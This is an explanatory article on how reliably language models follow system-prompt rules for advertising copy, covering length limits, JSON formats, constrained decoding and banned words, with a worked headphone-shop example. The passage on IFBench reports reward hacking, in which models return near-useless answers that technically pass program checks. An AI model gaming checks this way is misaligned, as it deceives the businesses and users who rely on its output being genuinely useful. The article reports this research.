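# System-prompt rules for commercial writing by language models and how reliably they hold

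## What a system prompt is and what commercial prompts ask for

A system prompt is text that a business gives a language model before any user's message to govern every reply. Businesses use system prompts to set rules for the advertisements, product descriptions and marketing emails that models write, such as the maximum headline length, banned words, tone and call to action. The rules stay the same across requests, and only the product changes. Advertising platforms also generate copy for their customers. Google's *Create messaging that reflects your brand and the products and services*, a help page for advertisers, describes a setting that can use generative AI to write extra headlines and descriptions for search ads.

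A rule here is one requirement that an output can follow or break, such as "at most 30 characters". Putting a rule in a system prompt makes a model more likely to follow it but does not force it to, because of how the model receives the prompt and how it learned to respond to one.

### One run of tokens

Language models read and write in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Google's *Use system instructions*, a page for software developers, puts a token at roughly four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 words. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, then the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, though Google notes that replies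 to the same prompt can still vary a little.

The same prompt can produce one headline that follows a rule and another that breaks it, so reliability is a rate, and a single good result proves little. Length limits are also difficult because the model generates a headline in tokens, not characters, and can't measure the finished headline before writing it. Many current models first write out their reasoning, where they can draft a headline and count its characters. This makes a limit easier to meet, although the model still generates the final text one token at a time.

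Software joins the system prompt and the user's message into one input for the model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, calls "a single flat token sequence". Special tokens show which part came from whom. OpenAI (2025) describes one such scheme in its guide to the Harmony format, which its gpt-oss models use. One marker opens each message, a header names the role, a second marker starts the content and a third closes the message. For an advertisement, the sequence would hold the shop's rules under one role and the product details under the user's role. It would end with the header for the assistant's message, and the model would then write that message.

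In OpenAI's Harmony format, the "system" message holds basic information such as the current date. A business puts its rules in a "developer" message, which the guide equates with what is usually called the system prompt. When instructions conflict, OpenAI gives priority to the system message, then the developer message, then the user's. Researchers call this order the instruction hierarchy.

The role markers are ordinary tokens, and the model has to learn how to treat them during training. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned models to tell system text from user text and found that the models relied partly on shortcuts, such as the kind of task an instruction described and how close it was to the start of the prompt. They worked mainly with small open models, so the result shows what this kind of training can produce but is little evidence of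 how often today's commercial systems go wrong.

### Trained, not enforced

After its first training, on large amounts of text, a model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it on examples that pair a prompt with a good reply. Reinforcement learning usually follows: the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. *RLSR* (2025) lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the typical stages of training. The scores can come from code or from another model. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) uses code to score how well replies follow the rules that code can check, and a trained reward model to score the rest.

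The precedence of the system prompt comes from the same process. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe it as "not directly programmed but learned" and conclude that it is open to both accidental errors and deliberate manipulation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, the document that states how they should behave. Training may lag behind the written text, may accidentally teach contrary behavior, and can never cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. A shop's own combination of rules, applied to its own products, will very often be new to the model.

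Software can enforce some rules from outside the prompt. OpenAI tells developers that describing the output format in the developer message influences the model but does not guarantee the format, and that a guarantee requires enforcement while the model generates. This is done with constrained decoding, in which the software blocks, at each step, every token that would break the required format. The technique suits brackets and field names, but there is no comparable token-by-token test for a calm tone.

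Google's *System instructions for safety* similarly distinguishes instructions, which steer a model, from filters, which block harmful output. According to the page, well-written instructions were often more effective than filters at producing safe text in Google's own tests. An unenforced rule may therefore hold very well, but finding out requires counting how often the model follows it.

### The rules businesses write

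In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts from company releases and public repositories and sorted their contents into seven topics. Commercial rules fall mostly under communication style and compliance. Other topics include the model's role and the tools it can use. The collection contains only published or extracted prompts, so it is a better guide to what prompts contain than to what marketing departments write in private. Common uses listed in Google's *Set system instructions* include setting a persona, specifying an output format such as bullet points, and banning a subject such as politics.

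One test prompt from Mu and colleagues, adapted from a real assistant for cold sales emails, includes the line "Your tone is always neutral and never too excited" and limits each email to a single prospect. The real prompts they collected averaged 5.1 rules each, not counting vague requests, such as to be humorous. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, wrote 21 rules for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. These include required and forbidden keywords, sentences of at most 25 words, a placeholder for the customer's first name, a set tone, support for every significant claim, and no "best" or "greatest" without a source. None of the rules covers the call to action, a phrase such as "Order today" that most advertisements use to prompt the reader to act.

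A prompt for a fictional headphone shop brings the main types together:

> You write advertisements for Fernhill Audio, a headphone shop. For each product you receive, follow these rules.
>
> 1. Reply with a JSON object that has two fields, "headline" and "body", and nothing else.
> 2. The headline has at most 30 characters.
> 3. The body has at most 90 characters.
> 4. Never use the word "cheap".
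> 5. Never name a competitor.
> 6. Never mention a price.
> 7. Keep the tone calm.
> 8. Include exactly one call to action, and do not press the reader to hurry.

JSON is a text format with named fields, which lets other software pick out the headline and the body. The two length limits come from a real product. Google's *About responsive search ads* allows up to 30 characters in a headline and 90 in a description. Rules 4 to 6 are prohibitions, meaning they specify what must not appear.

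Some of these rules are easy for ordinary code to test and others are beyond it.

| Rule type | Rules in the example | What code can test | What takes a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2, 3 | Number of characters | Nothing |
| Output format | 1 | Whether the JSON is valid and has the right fields | Nothing |
| Banned words | 4 | Whether "cheap" occurs | Nothing, once the shop has decided whether "cheaper" counts |
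| Banned claims or subjects | 5, 6 | Listed rival names, currency signs | An unlisted rival; "costs less than a dinner for two" |
| Tone | 7 | Exclamation marks, capital letters | Whether the text sounds calm |
| Call to action | 8 | Stock phrases such as "buy now" | Whether a sentence invites, and whether it hurries |

The price rule shows why rules in the middle of the table are hard to check with a program. A program that looks for a currency sign will catch "€129" and miss the dinner for two, yet both tell the reader roughly what the headphones cost. Business owners who want to keep out an idea tend to think of the prohibition as a list of words.

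### Program checks and model judges

A program check is a test run by ordinary code. It gives the same result on the same text every time and costs almost nothing. For rules that code cannot test, researchers usually ask a second language model, called a model judge, whether a text follows the rule. Purpura and colleagues used both methods. Code checked the formatting, vocabulary and sentence-length rules, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored tone, claims and superlatives from 1 to 10. The researchers then converted all scores to pass or fail at the halfway mark, so a text that only half followed a rule could pass.

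Judges also make mistakes. On a sample of 250 responses, the judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, against 0.94 between the experts themselves. Purpura and colleagues call this highly reliable. It is good enough to distinguish a rule that mostly holds from one that mostly fails, but not to tell whether a new wording raised compliance from 95% to 97%. Mu and colleagues' judge matched their own labels 94% of the time on 134 responses, which they attribute to very specific criteria, with the relevant rules marked for each prompt. A shop could similarly replace "calm" with a narrower rule, such as a ban on deadlines and exclamation marks.

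### Two pass rates

Suppose the user's message describes wireless headphones with soft ear pads and a 40-hour battery, priced at 129 euros. This output keeps all eight rules:

```json
{"headline": "Music for the quiet hours",
 "body": "Wireless headphones with a 40-hour battery. Try a pair in our shop."}
```

The headline has 25 characters and the body 67. The price is in the user's message and stays out of the advertisement. A second output breaks two rules:

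```json
{"headline": "Wireless headphones for quiet hours",
 "body": "Soft ear pads and a 40-hour battery. Please order today, while stock lasts."}
```

Its headline is 35 characters long, which is over the limit, and a program can catch that. The body is within its limit, but "today, while stock lasts" presses the reader to hurry. A strict judge might also decide that this makes the text not calm, and count three broken rules instead of two.

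On the milder reading, the two advertisements pass 14 of 16 rule checks, so the per-rule pass rate (the share of individual checks passed) is 87.5%. The whole-response pass rate (the share of outputs that keep every rule) is 50%, because only one of the two advertisements keeps them all.

The gap between the pass rate for a single rule and the pass rate for a whole response widens as rules are added. If each of *n* rules holds with probability *p* and failures are independent, a whole response passes with probability *p*ⁿ. Eight rules that each hold 95% of the time give 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If failures are not independent, the whole-response rate can range from 60%, when they never coincide, to 95%, when they always occur in the same responses. The whole-response rate matters most to a business that publishes without review, while the rate for each rule is more useful for deciding which rule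 to fix.

Published names for these figures are inconsistent. "Prompt-level accuracy" usually means the whole-response rate, but Purpura and colleagues use almost the same name for the average share of rules that a response keeps.

### IFEval and what a benchmark score covers

Program-checked tests of this kind go back to IFEval, a benchmark (a standard test set for comparing models) that Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Human evaluation was slow and expensive, and a model judge was only as good as the judging model. It was also unclear what standard to apply to a request such as "write with a funny tone". The team therefore used only rules that a simple program can verify, 25 types in all, and wrote 541 prompts containing one or more of them. To make the prompts, they attached one to three random rules to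 a basic task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Several of the 25 types would suit a marketing prompt: forbidden words, required keywords, a maximum word count, JSON output and a fixed closing phrase. Others, such as a ban on commas or a set number of occurrences of one letter, would not. The length rules count words, sentences and paragraphs, but not characters, the unit advertising platforms use.

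Zhou and colleagues also found that program checks can reject replies that follow the instructions. A model told to end an email with a certain postscript might put it in bold, and a plain text search would miss it because of the asterisks. They report both a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts a reply if it passes once the program strips out asterisks, the first line or the last line. An opening like "Sure, here it is:" therefore doesn't count against a reply in the loose score. The strict score is more relevant to a shop whose software sends replies straight to an advertising platform, because that opening would go out with the advertisement.

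The first strict results are now only of historical interest. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of individual rules and all the rules in 76.89% of prompts; for PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, the figures were 55.76% and 43.07%. Each model's two rates are fairly close because an IFEval prompt contains only 1.54 rules on average, according to Purpura and colleagues, compared with eight in the headphone prompt.

A business can infer from a good score on such a test that a model can follow short, explicit, checkable requests, and it can compare models fairly on the same prompts. The test does not cover claims, tone or how a call to action is made. IFEval also puts the rules in the user's message. When Mu and colleagues moved the rules to the system prompt and left the task in the user's message, they found that models good at following rules in one place were not always good at following them in the other.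 Newer tests are harder but have the same limitations. IFBench, a successor with 58 rule types according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), still relies on programs to check responses.

A program that checks a rule also ignores whether the text is any good. The output `{"headline": "Headphones", "body": "Visit us."}` keeps all eight of Fernhill Audio's rules but would sell very little. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) showed on IFBench that leading models also give poor answers that pass the checks. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question with the added rule that the answer contain exactly five numbers, it returned little more than the digits 0 to 4 and got full marks. Three model judges rated that answer 2.00 out of 10 for quality, against 9.33 for the same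 model's answer without the rule. Among the models tested, those with higher rule scores tended to give poorer answers.

Training may be part of the cause, since developers can reward models for passing checks run by a program. When Yoon and colleagues trained five small model configurations this way, the average rule score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. When they added a bonus for replies that were still plausible answers to the bare request, quality held at 4.59, but the rule score rose only to 34.64. The quality ratings come from model judges, which have the weaknesses already described, but judging error probably doesn't explain a fall of a third. These results give a business choosing a model reason to read some of the advertisements it writes as well as its score.

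Evidence on how reliably rules hold comes from three kinds of sources. In controlled experiments, researchers fix the task, vary the rule or the model, and count the failures. These experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually use invented products and test prompts. Measurements from advertising systems in use cover real products at real volume, but the companies running them decide what to publish and often change several things at once. Case reports can show that a rule failed, and sometimes how someone fixed it, but they cannot give a failure rate because nobody counted the outputs that went right.

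## Experiments on length limits and output formats

Length limits are harder to secure than output formats, for which software can take over most of the work from the model.

### Why models miscount

"Noise-Cancelling Headphones" has 27 characters, counting the hyphen and the space, so it fits a 30-character headline with three to spare. A model writes the phrase as perhaps seven tokens, by Google's rough figure of four characters each, and receives each token as a single unit rather than as separate letters. Counting the characters would require working out the length of each token and adding the lengths together.

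*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters count the characters in a word. Models that answered without reasoning first were right 97.7% of the time for dictionary words one token long, but 46.2% of the time for those of six or more tokens. Models that reasoned first did better, but their accuracy also fell, from 100% to 75%.

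Words with more tokens are usually longer, which could explain part of the fall. The researchers therefore also tested random strings of letters with the same lengths as the words. Tokens in these strings averaged 1.9 characters, against 3.2 in the English words. Across the benchmark's tasks, the random strings were easier than the words in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Familiar words gave the models little advantage, and having more letters in each token seems to have hurt their performance.

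Larger models count better. After four worked examples, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 got 69.8% of the counts right and the 27-billion version got 95.8%. Models were much worse at keeping track of position in a longer text. When Larni and colleagues asked for the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

To keep a headline within a length limit, a model has to plan the ending before it writes the beginning. Suppose it has written "Noise-Cancelling Headphones" and the most likely continuation is "for Travel". The full headline would have 38 characters. "Quiet Headphones for Travel" means much the same and has only 27, but the model would have had to choose "Quiet" as the first word. It can't go back and change that word unless it drafts the headline in its reasoning.

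In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models write 1,000 summaries with targets of 100 to 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how long it was. The errors in the models' answers grew with the length of the summary.

The researchers next paused the models at the end of each sentence and inserted a running count. When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies of 100 to 400 words, the share that came within 10 words of the target rose from 8.6% to 73.7%, with almost no change in quality. Software can evidently supply the count that the model lacks, but a count inserted at the end of a sentence comes too late to control the length of a headline.

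### LIFEBench: length rules from 16 to 8,192 words

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on length rules alone. It used 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including questions, summaries and creative writing, and combined each with ten lengths, doubling from 16 words to 8,192. Each length appeared in three rules, "equal to", "at most" and "at least", which gave 10,800 prompts.

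Scoring starts from the length deviation, which is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. A 60-word reply to a request for 50 words has a deviation of +0.2. Under an "equal to" rule, the Length Score is then:

- 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if the text is too long
- 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the text is too short

A 60-word reply scores 67 and a 40-word reply scores 37. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues penalize short texts more because a user can trim a long text more easily than complete a short one. Under an "at most" rule, any text within the limit scores 100, and a longer text loses points as it would under an "equal to" rule.

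Under "equal to" rules, 23 of the 26 models averaged less than 60. The best, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 75.4. Under "at most" rules, 19 models scored above 90.

High "at most" scores are less reassuring than they look for advertising, where most length rules are maximums, because they are not pass rates. By the same formula, Fernhill Audio's 35-character headline would score 72 out of 100, although it breaks the platform's limit. GPT-4o's average of 97 would be consistent with overrunning the limit by a sixth in about one reply out of ten, which a shop that publishes thousands of advertisements would notice.

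Scores fell as the target length grew. For targets up to 128 words, o3-mini stayed above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70, while eight models scored below 60. At 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40. Most commercial copy is at the short end of this range. In a separate test, 21 of the 26 models kept to the requested length less well as the source text grew, which is a reason to give the model a short product sheet rather than the whole manual.

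Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow length rules best. In its thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a reply, counted the words and revised the draft, which helped somewhat with short targets but not with long ones. The detailed results are more mixed. Thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "equal to" score from 55.4 to 61.3, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48.4 without thinking and 44.0 with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, also did worse than its ordinary model, V3. All 26 models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

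A program check is more reliable than a rule that tells the model to report its own length. In tests that asked for a word count after each text, models tended to understate the length of short texts that had run over and overstate the length of long texts that had fallen short. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, repeated the number in the instruction even when its text had a different length.

The wording of a length rule can somewhat affect how closely a model follows it. *BeLLMan* (2025) compared three wordings on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and "summarize in exactly N words" brought its summaries closest to the target length. In the same experiments, with targets of 100 to 1,000 words, larger models generally kept closer to the requested length.

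### LARFT: training a model to count

Developers can also train a model to keep to a length limit. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) combined two kinds of training in *LARFT*. The main one is reinforcement learning that rewards replies for being close to the target length. Each reply to a prompt with a word target gets a reward of 1 minus its relative error, so a text that is 20% off gets 0.8.

LARFT adds an exercise that trains the model to count the words in its own text. Replies that missed their length target are still useful for this, because a program can count their words correctly. The exercise has the most weight early in training and fades out by the end.

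The researchers trained four small open models and tested them on LIFEBench, leaving out targets above 4,000 words. The figures are average deviations from the requested length.

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% |

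LARFT cut the error by 49% to 69%, and in three of the four models the length reward alone achieved most of that reduction. Counting exercises hardly helped on their own (Llama-3.2-3B's Length Score went from 40.9 to 40.7), but they made the later reward training more effective. A model can apparently learn to count the length of a finished text without getting better at writing to a target length.

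Zhang, Du and colleagues also examined the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B at the first token of a reply. They could partly predict the reply's total length from that state, and the prediction worked best after LARFT. So the model seems to start with a rough plan for length, though it keeps no explicit count.

After LARFT, three of the four models scored lower on IFEval. Llama-3.1-8B dropped the most, from 85.9 to 81.4, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82.5% to 74.5%. Training it with the length reward alone lowered its IFEval score further, to 73.4. A business that uses a closed model through a provider generally can't apply such training itself. Even the lowest remaining error, 11%, would put a 50-word description five or six words off.

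### Character limits, token caps and verbosity settings

These writing experiments measure length in words, sentences or tokens, whereas advertising platforms count characters. Few studies directly test short character limits. *IFHierBench* (2026), a benchmark for rules that apply to one part of a reply, includes an example close to advertising. The reply must be a news brief in JSON whose "headline" field has at most 60 characters. The checking program parses the JSON and counts only the characters in that field. A shop would have to check its headlines the same way.

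*IFHierBench* also calculates in advance whether the rules are compatible. In the example, two required keywords, "report" and "policy", take up 13 characters with the space between them, so the headline must be between 13 and 60 characters long. The same calculation is worth doing for a real prompt. If every headline must contain "Noise-Cancelling Headphones" and the limit is 30 characters, only three are left, too few for the shop's name. Long keywords were part of the reason most of Amazon's first headlines exceeded 30 characters, according to *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025).

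A token cap, unlike a requested length, is a setting that stops generation after a fixed number of tokens. The cap always holds, but the model does not shape its text to fit, so the text ends wherever it reaches the cap. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 hard mathematics problems and asked for a long JSON reply. A cap of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of the replies, and nearly all of those were wrong. A cap of 8,192 cut off only 2%, and accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%.

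A cap of eight tokens on a headline could cut a word in half, and if the headline sits inside JSON, the closing brace would be missing too. Token caps help control cost, as long as they are well above the longest text the business expects.

Some providers also offer a verbosity setting. OpenAI's has three levels, low, medium and high, which generally make replies shorter or longer. No level sets a word or character limit, so the setting can't replace a length rule or a check.

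### Three ways to get JSON

The first rule in Fernhill Audio's prompt asks for a JSON object with two fields. A request like this relies entirely on the model to produce valid JSON, and even a single model's reliability can vary by task. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that a program could not read the JSON in 0.15% of Llama 3 8B's replies to a word puzzle and 22.75% of its replies to school mathematics problems. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, both rates were close to zero.

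A provider's JSON mode is a setting outside the prompt that makes the model return JSON, usually without specifying which fields. A reply with the fields "title" and "text" would be valid JSON, but software that looks for "headline" and "body" could not use it. Tam and colleagues assumed JSON mode was a form of constrained decoding, while a later critic of their work described it as the product of fine-tuning, with no guarantee about the result.

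Constrained decoding blocks, at every step, any token that would break a schema, which is a formal description of the fields a reply must have and what each may contain. Providers often sell the method as "structured outputs". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared the same kinds of request with and without it, mainly on open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. With a prompt alone, 65.0% of the JSON replies were valid. Constrained decoding raised this to 96.2%. A reply can still be incomplete if, for example, it reaches a token cap before the final brace.

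### Constrained decoding on the headphone prompt

For Fernhill Audio, the schema would require "headline" and then "body", each containing text. At every step, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid reply, sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100% again. As a formula, with ∝ meaning "proportional to":

p(token, constrained) ∝ p(token) × 1 if the token is valid, or × 0 if it is not

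Suppose the model's first probabilities are 60% for "Sure", 30% for an opening brace and 10% for everything else. Without the constraint, the reply would probably begin with a friendly sentence that breaks the first rule. With it, the brace is the only valid choice and its probability becomes 100%. The reply then continues like this:

| Written so far | What can come next |
|---|---|
| `{` | The field name `"headline"` |
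| `{"headline": "` | Almost any text, or a closing quotation mark |
| `{"headline": "Music for the quiet hours"` | A comma and the field name `"body"` |
| The same, followed by a finished body | The closing brace, and then the end of the reply |

Inside the headline, the JSON format rules out few of the model's choices. After "Music for the quiet hours", the model might assign a probability of 70% to the closing quotation mark, 20% to "at" and 10% to a line break. JSON does not permit a bare line break inside a text field, so the software removes that option, and the other two probabilities rise to about 78% and 22%.

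Some software can enforce a character limit in the same way. In a demonstration of one such tool, the developer capped a field at 250 characters. A 30-character cap on the headline would therefore hold, but the result could still be poor, because the method blocks tokens one at a time and, as Lee and colleagues point out, does not account for where the remaining choices lead. After "Noise-Cancelling Headphones", a space and the word "for" would take four characters, one too many, but a space and "in" would fit exactly. The model could then write "Noise-Cancelling Headphones in", which makes no sense as a headline, and have to stop there.

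A valid structure also guarantees nothing about the truth of the content. The headphones in the earlier example have a 40-hour battery and cost 129 euros, yet this reply satisfies the schema:

```json
{"headline": "Cheap 60-hour headphones",
 "body": "Only 99 euros. Hurry!"}
```

Both figures are false, and the text breaks the rules on "cheap", prices and pressing the reader to hurry. A strict schema can also make an honest reply impossible. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* describes a system that extracts data from receipts and is given a picture of an elephant. The right reply is that there is no receipt, but a schema with only receipt fields has no place for it. A shop could add a field for reporting problems, such as missing product details, so that the model need not invent those details.

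Lee and colleagues saw a similar failure with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Under constrained decoding in XML, another format with named fields, it often put a placeholder in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It got 29.5% of the mathematics problems right, against 86.7% for the older GPT-5-nano on the same prompt. The placeholder problem did not occur in JSON. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON.

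Another option is to check each finished reply and try again if it fails. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, an account of a company that sells constrained decoding, calls retries expensive, slow and unreliable. Retrying a short headline costs little, however. If 80% of attempts keep a limit and the attempts are independent, three in a row fail only 0.8% of the time. The attempts are not independent if the product's name alone exceeds the limit, and then retrying won't help.

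### Does a required format lower quality?

Tam and colleagues started the dispute over output formats in 2024, when they had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, answer the same tasks in free text and in several structured formats. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter, but classification tasks, in which the model picks from a fixed list, often went better in JSON mode. One cause of the drop in reasoning accuracy was the order of the fields. On a puzzle that asked for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

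In *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by the software company .txt in November 2024, Kurt objected that the comparison was unfair. The prompts for free text and JSON differed, and one JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. Kurt wrote new prompts for Llama 3 8B and reran three of the reasoning tasks. Constrained output scored slightly higher on all three, for example 77% against 73% on the name puzzle. The company sells software for constrained decoding, but it published its code, and an independent developer got similar results.

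That developer, Castillo (2024), then tested GPT-4o-mini in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. Format made little difference on two of the three tasks. On the third, tracking objects as people swapped them, accuracy was 95% in free text and 90% with a schema. When the prompt included three examples, the gap was wider, with 93% in free text and 66% with a schema. Tam and colleagues' prompts were flawed, as Kurt said, but better ones did not remove the effect for every model and task.

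In 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether the loss came from requesting a format or from constrained decoding by keeping the prompt the same and switching constrained decoding on and off. They found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt alone requested the format, and in the other three it appeared only with constrained decoding. Most of the loss therefore came from the request itself. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when the prompt alone requested the format.

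Fan found that the loss depends on how hard the task is for the model. On easy mathematics problems, no format made a significant difference. On hard problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34%. Schema size also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90% with a single reasoning field but 55% with a long nested schema, partly because of the token cap. Fan also cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which is consistent with the loss being limited to hard tasks and weaker models.

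Scores measured on a commercial service may not hold when the test is repeated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the long schema in Fan's first run, but 60% and 63% in later repeats. Its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan suspects that the provider changed something, which a customer could not easily confirm.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and logic, where an answer is right or wrong. Lee and colleagues also tested 500 writing tasks, scored by a model judge, but they report writing scores only for LaTeX, a markup language for documents. Asking for LaTeX lowered quality in all the models shown, by 4.8 points out of 100 for GPT-5-nano and by 13.7 for Qwen3-8B. The scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the markup, so the judge was not merely reacting to it. It is still unknown whether asking for two JSON fields does similar harm to an advertisement.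 The task is easier and the format much simpler, so a large loss seems unlikely with a strong model.

Having the model write first and format afterwards recovered much of the lost quality in these tests, but it required a second request. Hidden reasoning before the reply helped with mathematics but did not reliably help with writing. For two short fields, a shop could instead ask for the headline on one line and the body on the next, then use ordinary code to count the characters and build the JSON.

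## Experiments on banned words and subjects

Ordinary code can easily find a banned word such as "cheap" in an advertisement, but it can't write a good replacement, so a shop still needs the model to leave the word out. How often the model does so depends largely on how likely it would be to use the word without the rule.

### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested bans on single words. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was asked to complete prompts such as "The capital of France is ___" with exactly one English word. A second version of each prompt also told the model not to use the expected word, here "Paris". The 2,500 prompts covered idioms, facts, common sense, creative sentences and deliberately surreal ones. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt that included the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted a violation whenever the forbidden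 word appeared as a whole word.

Semantic pressure, written P₀, is the chance that the model would have used the word without the prohibition. Rana calculates it by adding up the probabilities of every form in which the word could open the answer, such as "Paris" or "PARIS". Each is multiplied by the probability that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" does not count:

P₀ = sum over all forms of P(form) × P(the word ends after it)

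A curve fitted to the 40,000 answers then gives the chance of a violation:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a word with P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. For P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the rate is about 39%. The observed rates were:

| P₀ without the prohibition | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
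|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

The curve smooths over a jump at the top, where the rate doubles from one row to the next. It also fits averages much better than individual prompts, which varied widely at every level of pressure.

A shop can estimate how often a model would use a banned word by generating a hundred advertisements without the rule and counting those that contain the word. If "cheap" appears in two of them, the rule is seldom needed. If it appears in sixty, the shop should expect the rule to fail regularly and search every finished text for the word.

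### Where the suppression fails

A language model passes its input through layers that each add to an internal state, then turns the final state into probabilities for the next token. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana calculated the probability the model would have given the forbidden word if it had stopped after each layer. This probability was close to zero through layer 21 in every group of prompts and rose only in layers 22 to 27.

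Successes and failures also separate in those late layers. Rana classed a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer under the prohibition contained the forbidden word. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the word's final probability without the prohibition was nearly the same in failures (0.94) and successes (0.93). With the prohibition, it fell to 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes.

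In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, such as the instruction, and a feed-forward network then processes the state at the current position. The model computes probabilities from raw scores, and in the last layer attention lowered the forbidden word's score while the feed-forward network raised it. In the failures, the feed-forward network raised the score more than in the successes (by 12.4 compared with 9.7), and attention lowered it less (by 0.8 compared with 1.2).

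Rana used activation patching to test whether the late layers cause the difference. Rana ran the model on the prompt with the prohibition, but at one layer replaced its internal state at the answer position with the state from the run without the prohibition. If the replaced state carries the effect of the instruction, the swap should undo that effect.

Swaps in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In the successes, a swap at layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, so the late state had been suppressing the word. In the failures, a swap at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so the prohibition had made the word more likely. Rana chose 250 prompts for this test, spread evenly over the five levels of pressure, so failures at low pressure carry more weight than in the full set.

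### Does naming the word cause the failure?

Rana's results only partly support the popular explanation that prohibitions fail because naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, but also in 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out of the answer. In the remaining third, it made little difference.

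The harmful effect was concentrated among words the model was already unlikely to use. For prompts with P₀ below 0.2, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures. These changes roughly cancel out, so banning words the model would rarely have used achieved almost nothing on average. This is a reason to keep a list of banned words short and to leave out words that never appear in practice.

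Rana also checked whether the model's attention was higher on the forbidden word than on the words "Do not". It was higher in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this difference does not explain the failures. The first version of the paper lacked the comparison with successes and contained errors in the pressure measure and the patching. Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version, so older summaries may give different figures.

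*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models for the same effect. The researchers told each model not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of having just read the word. Several models were small or had no training in following instructions, and the most recent large one, gpt-oss-20b, showed little or no rebound.

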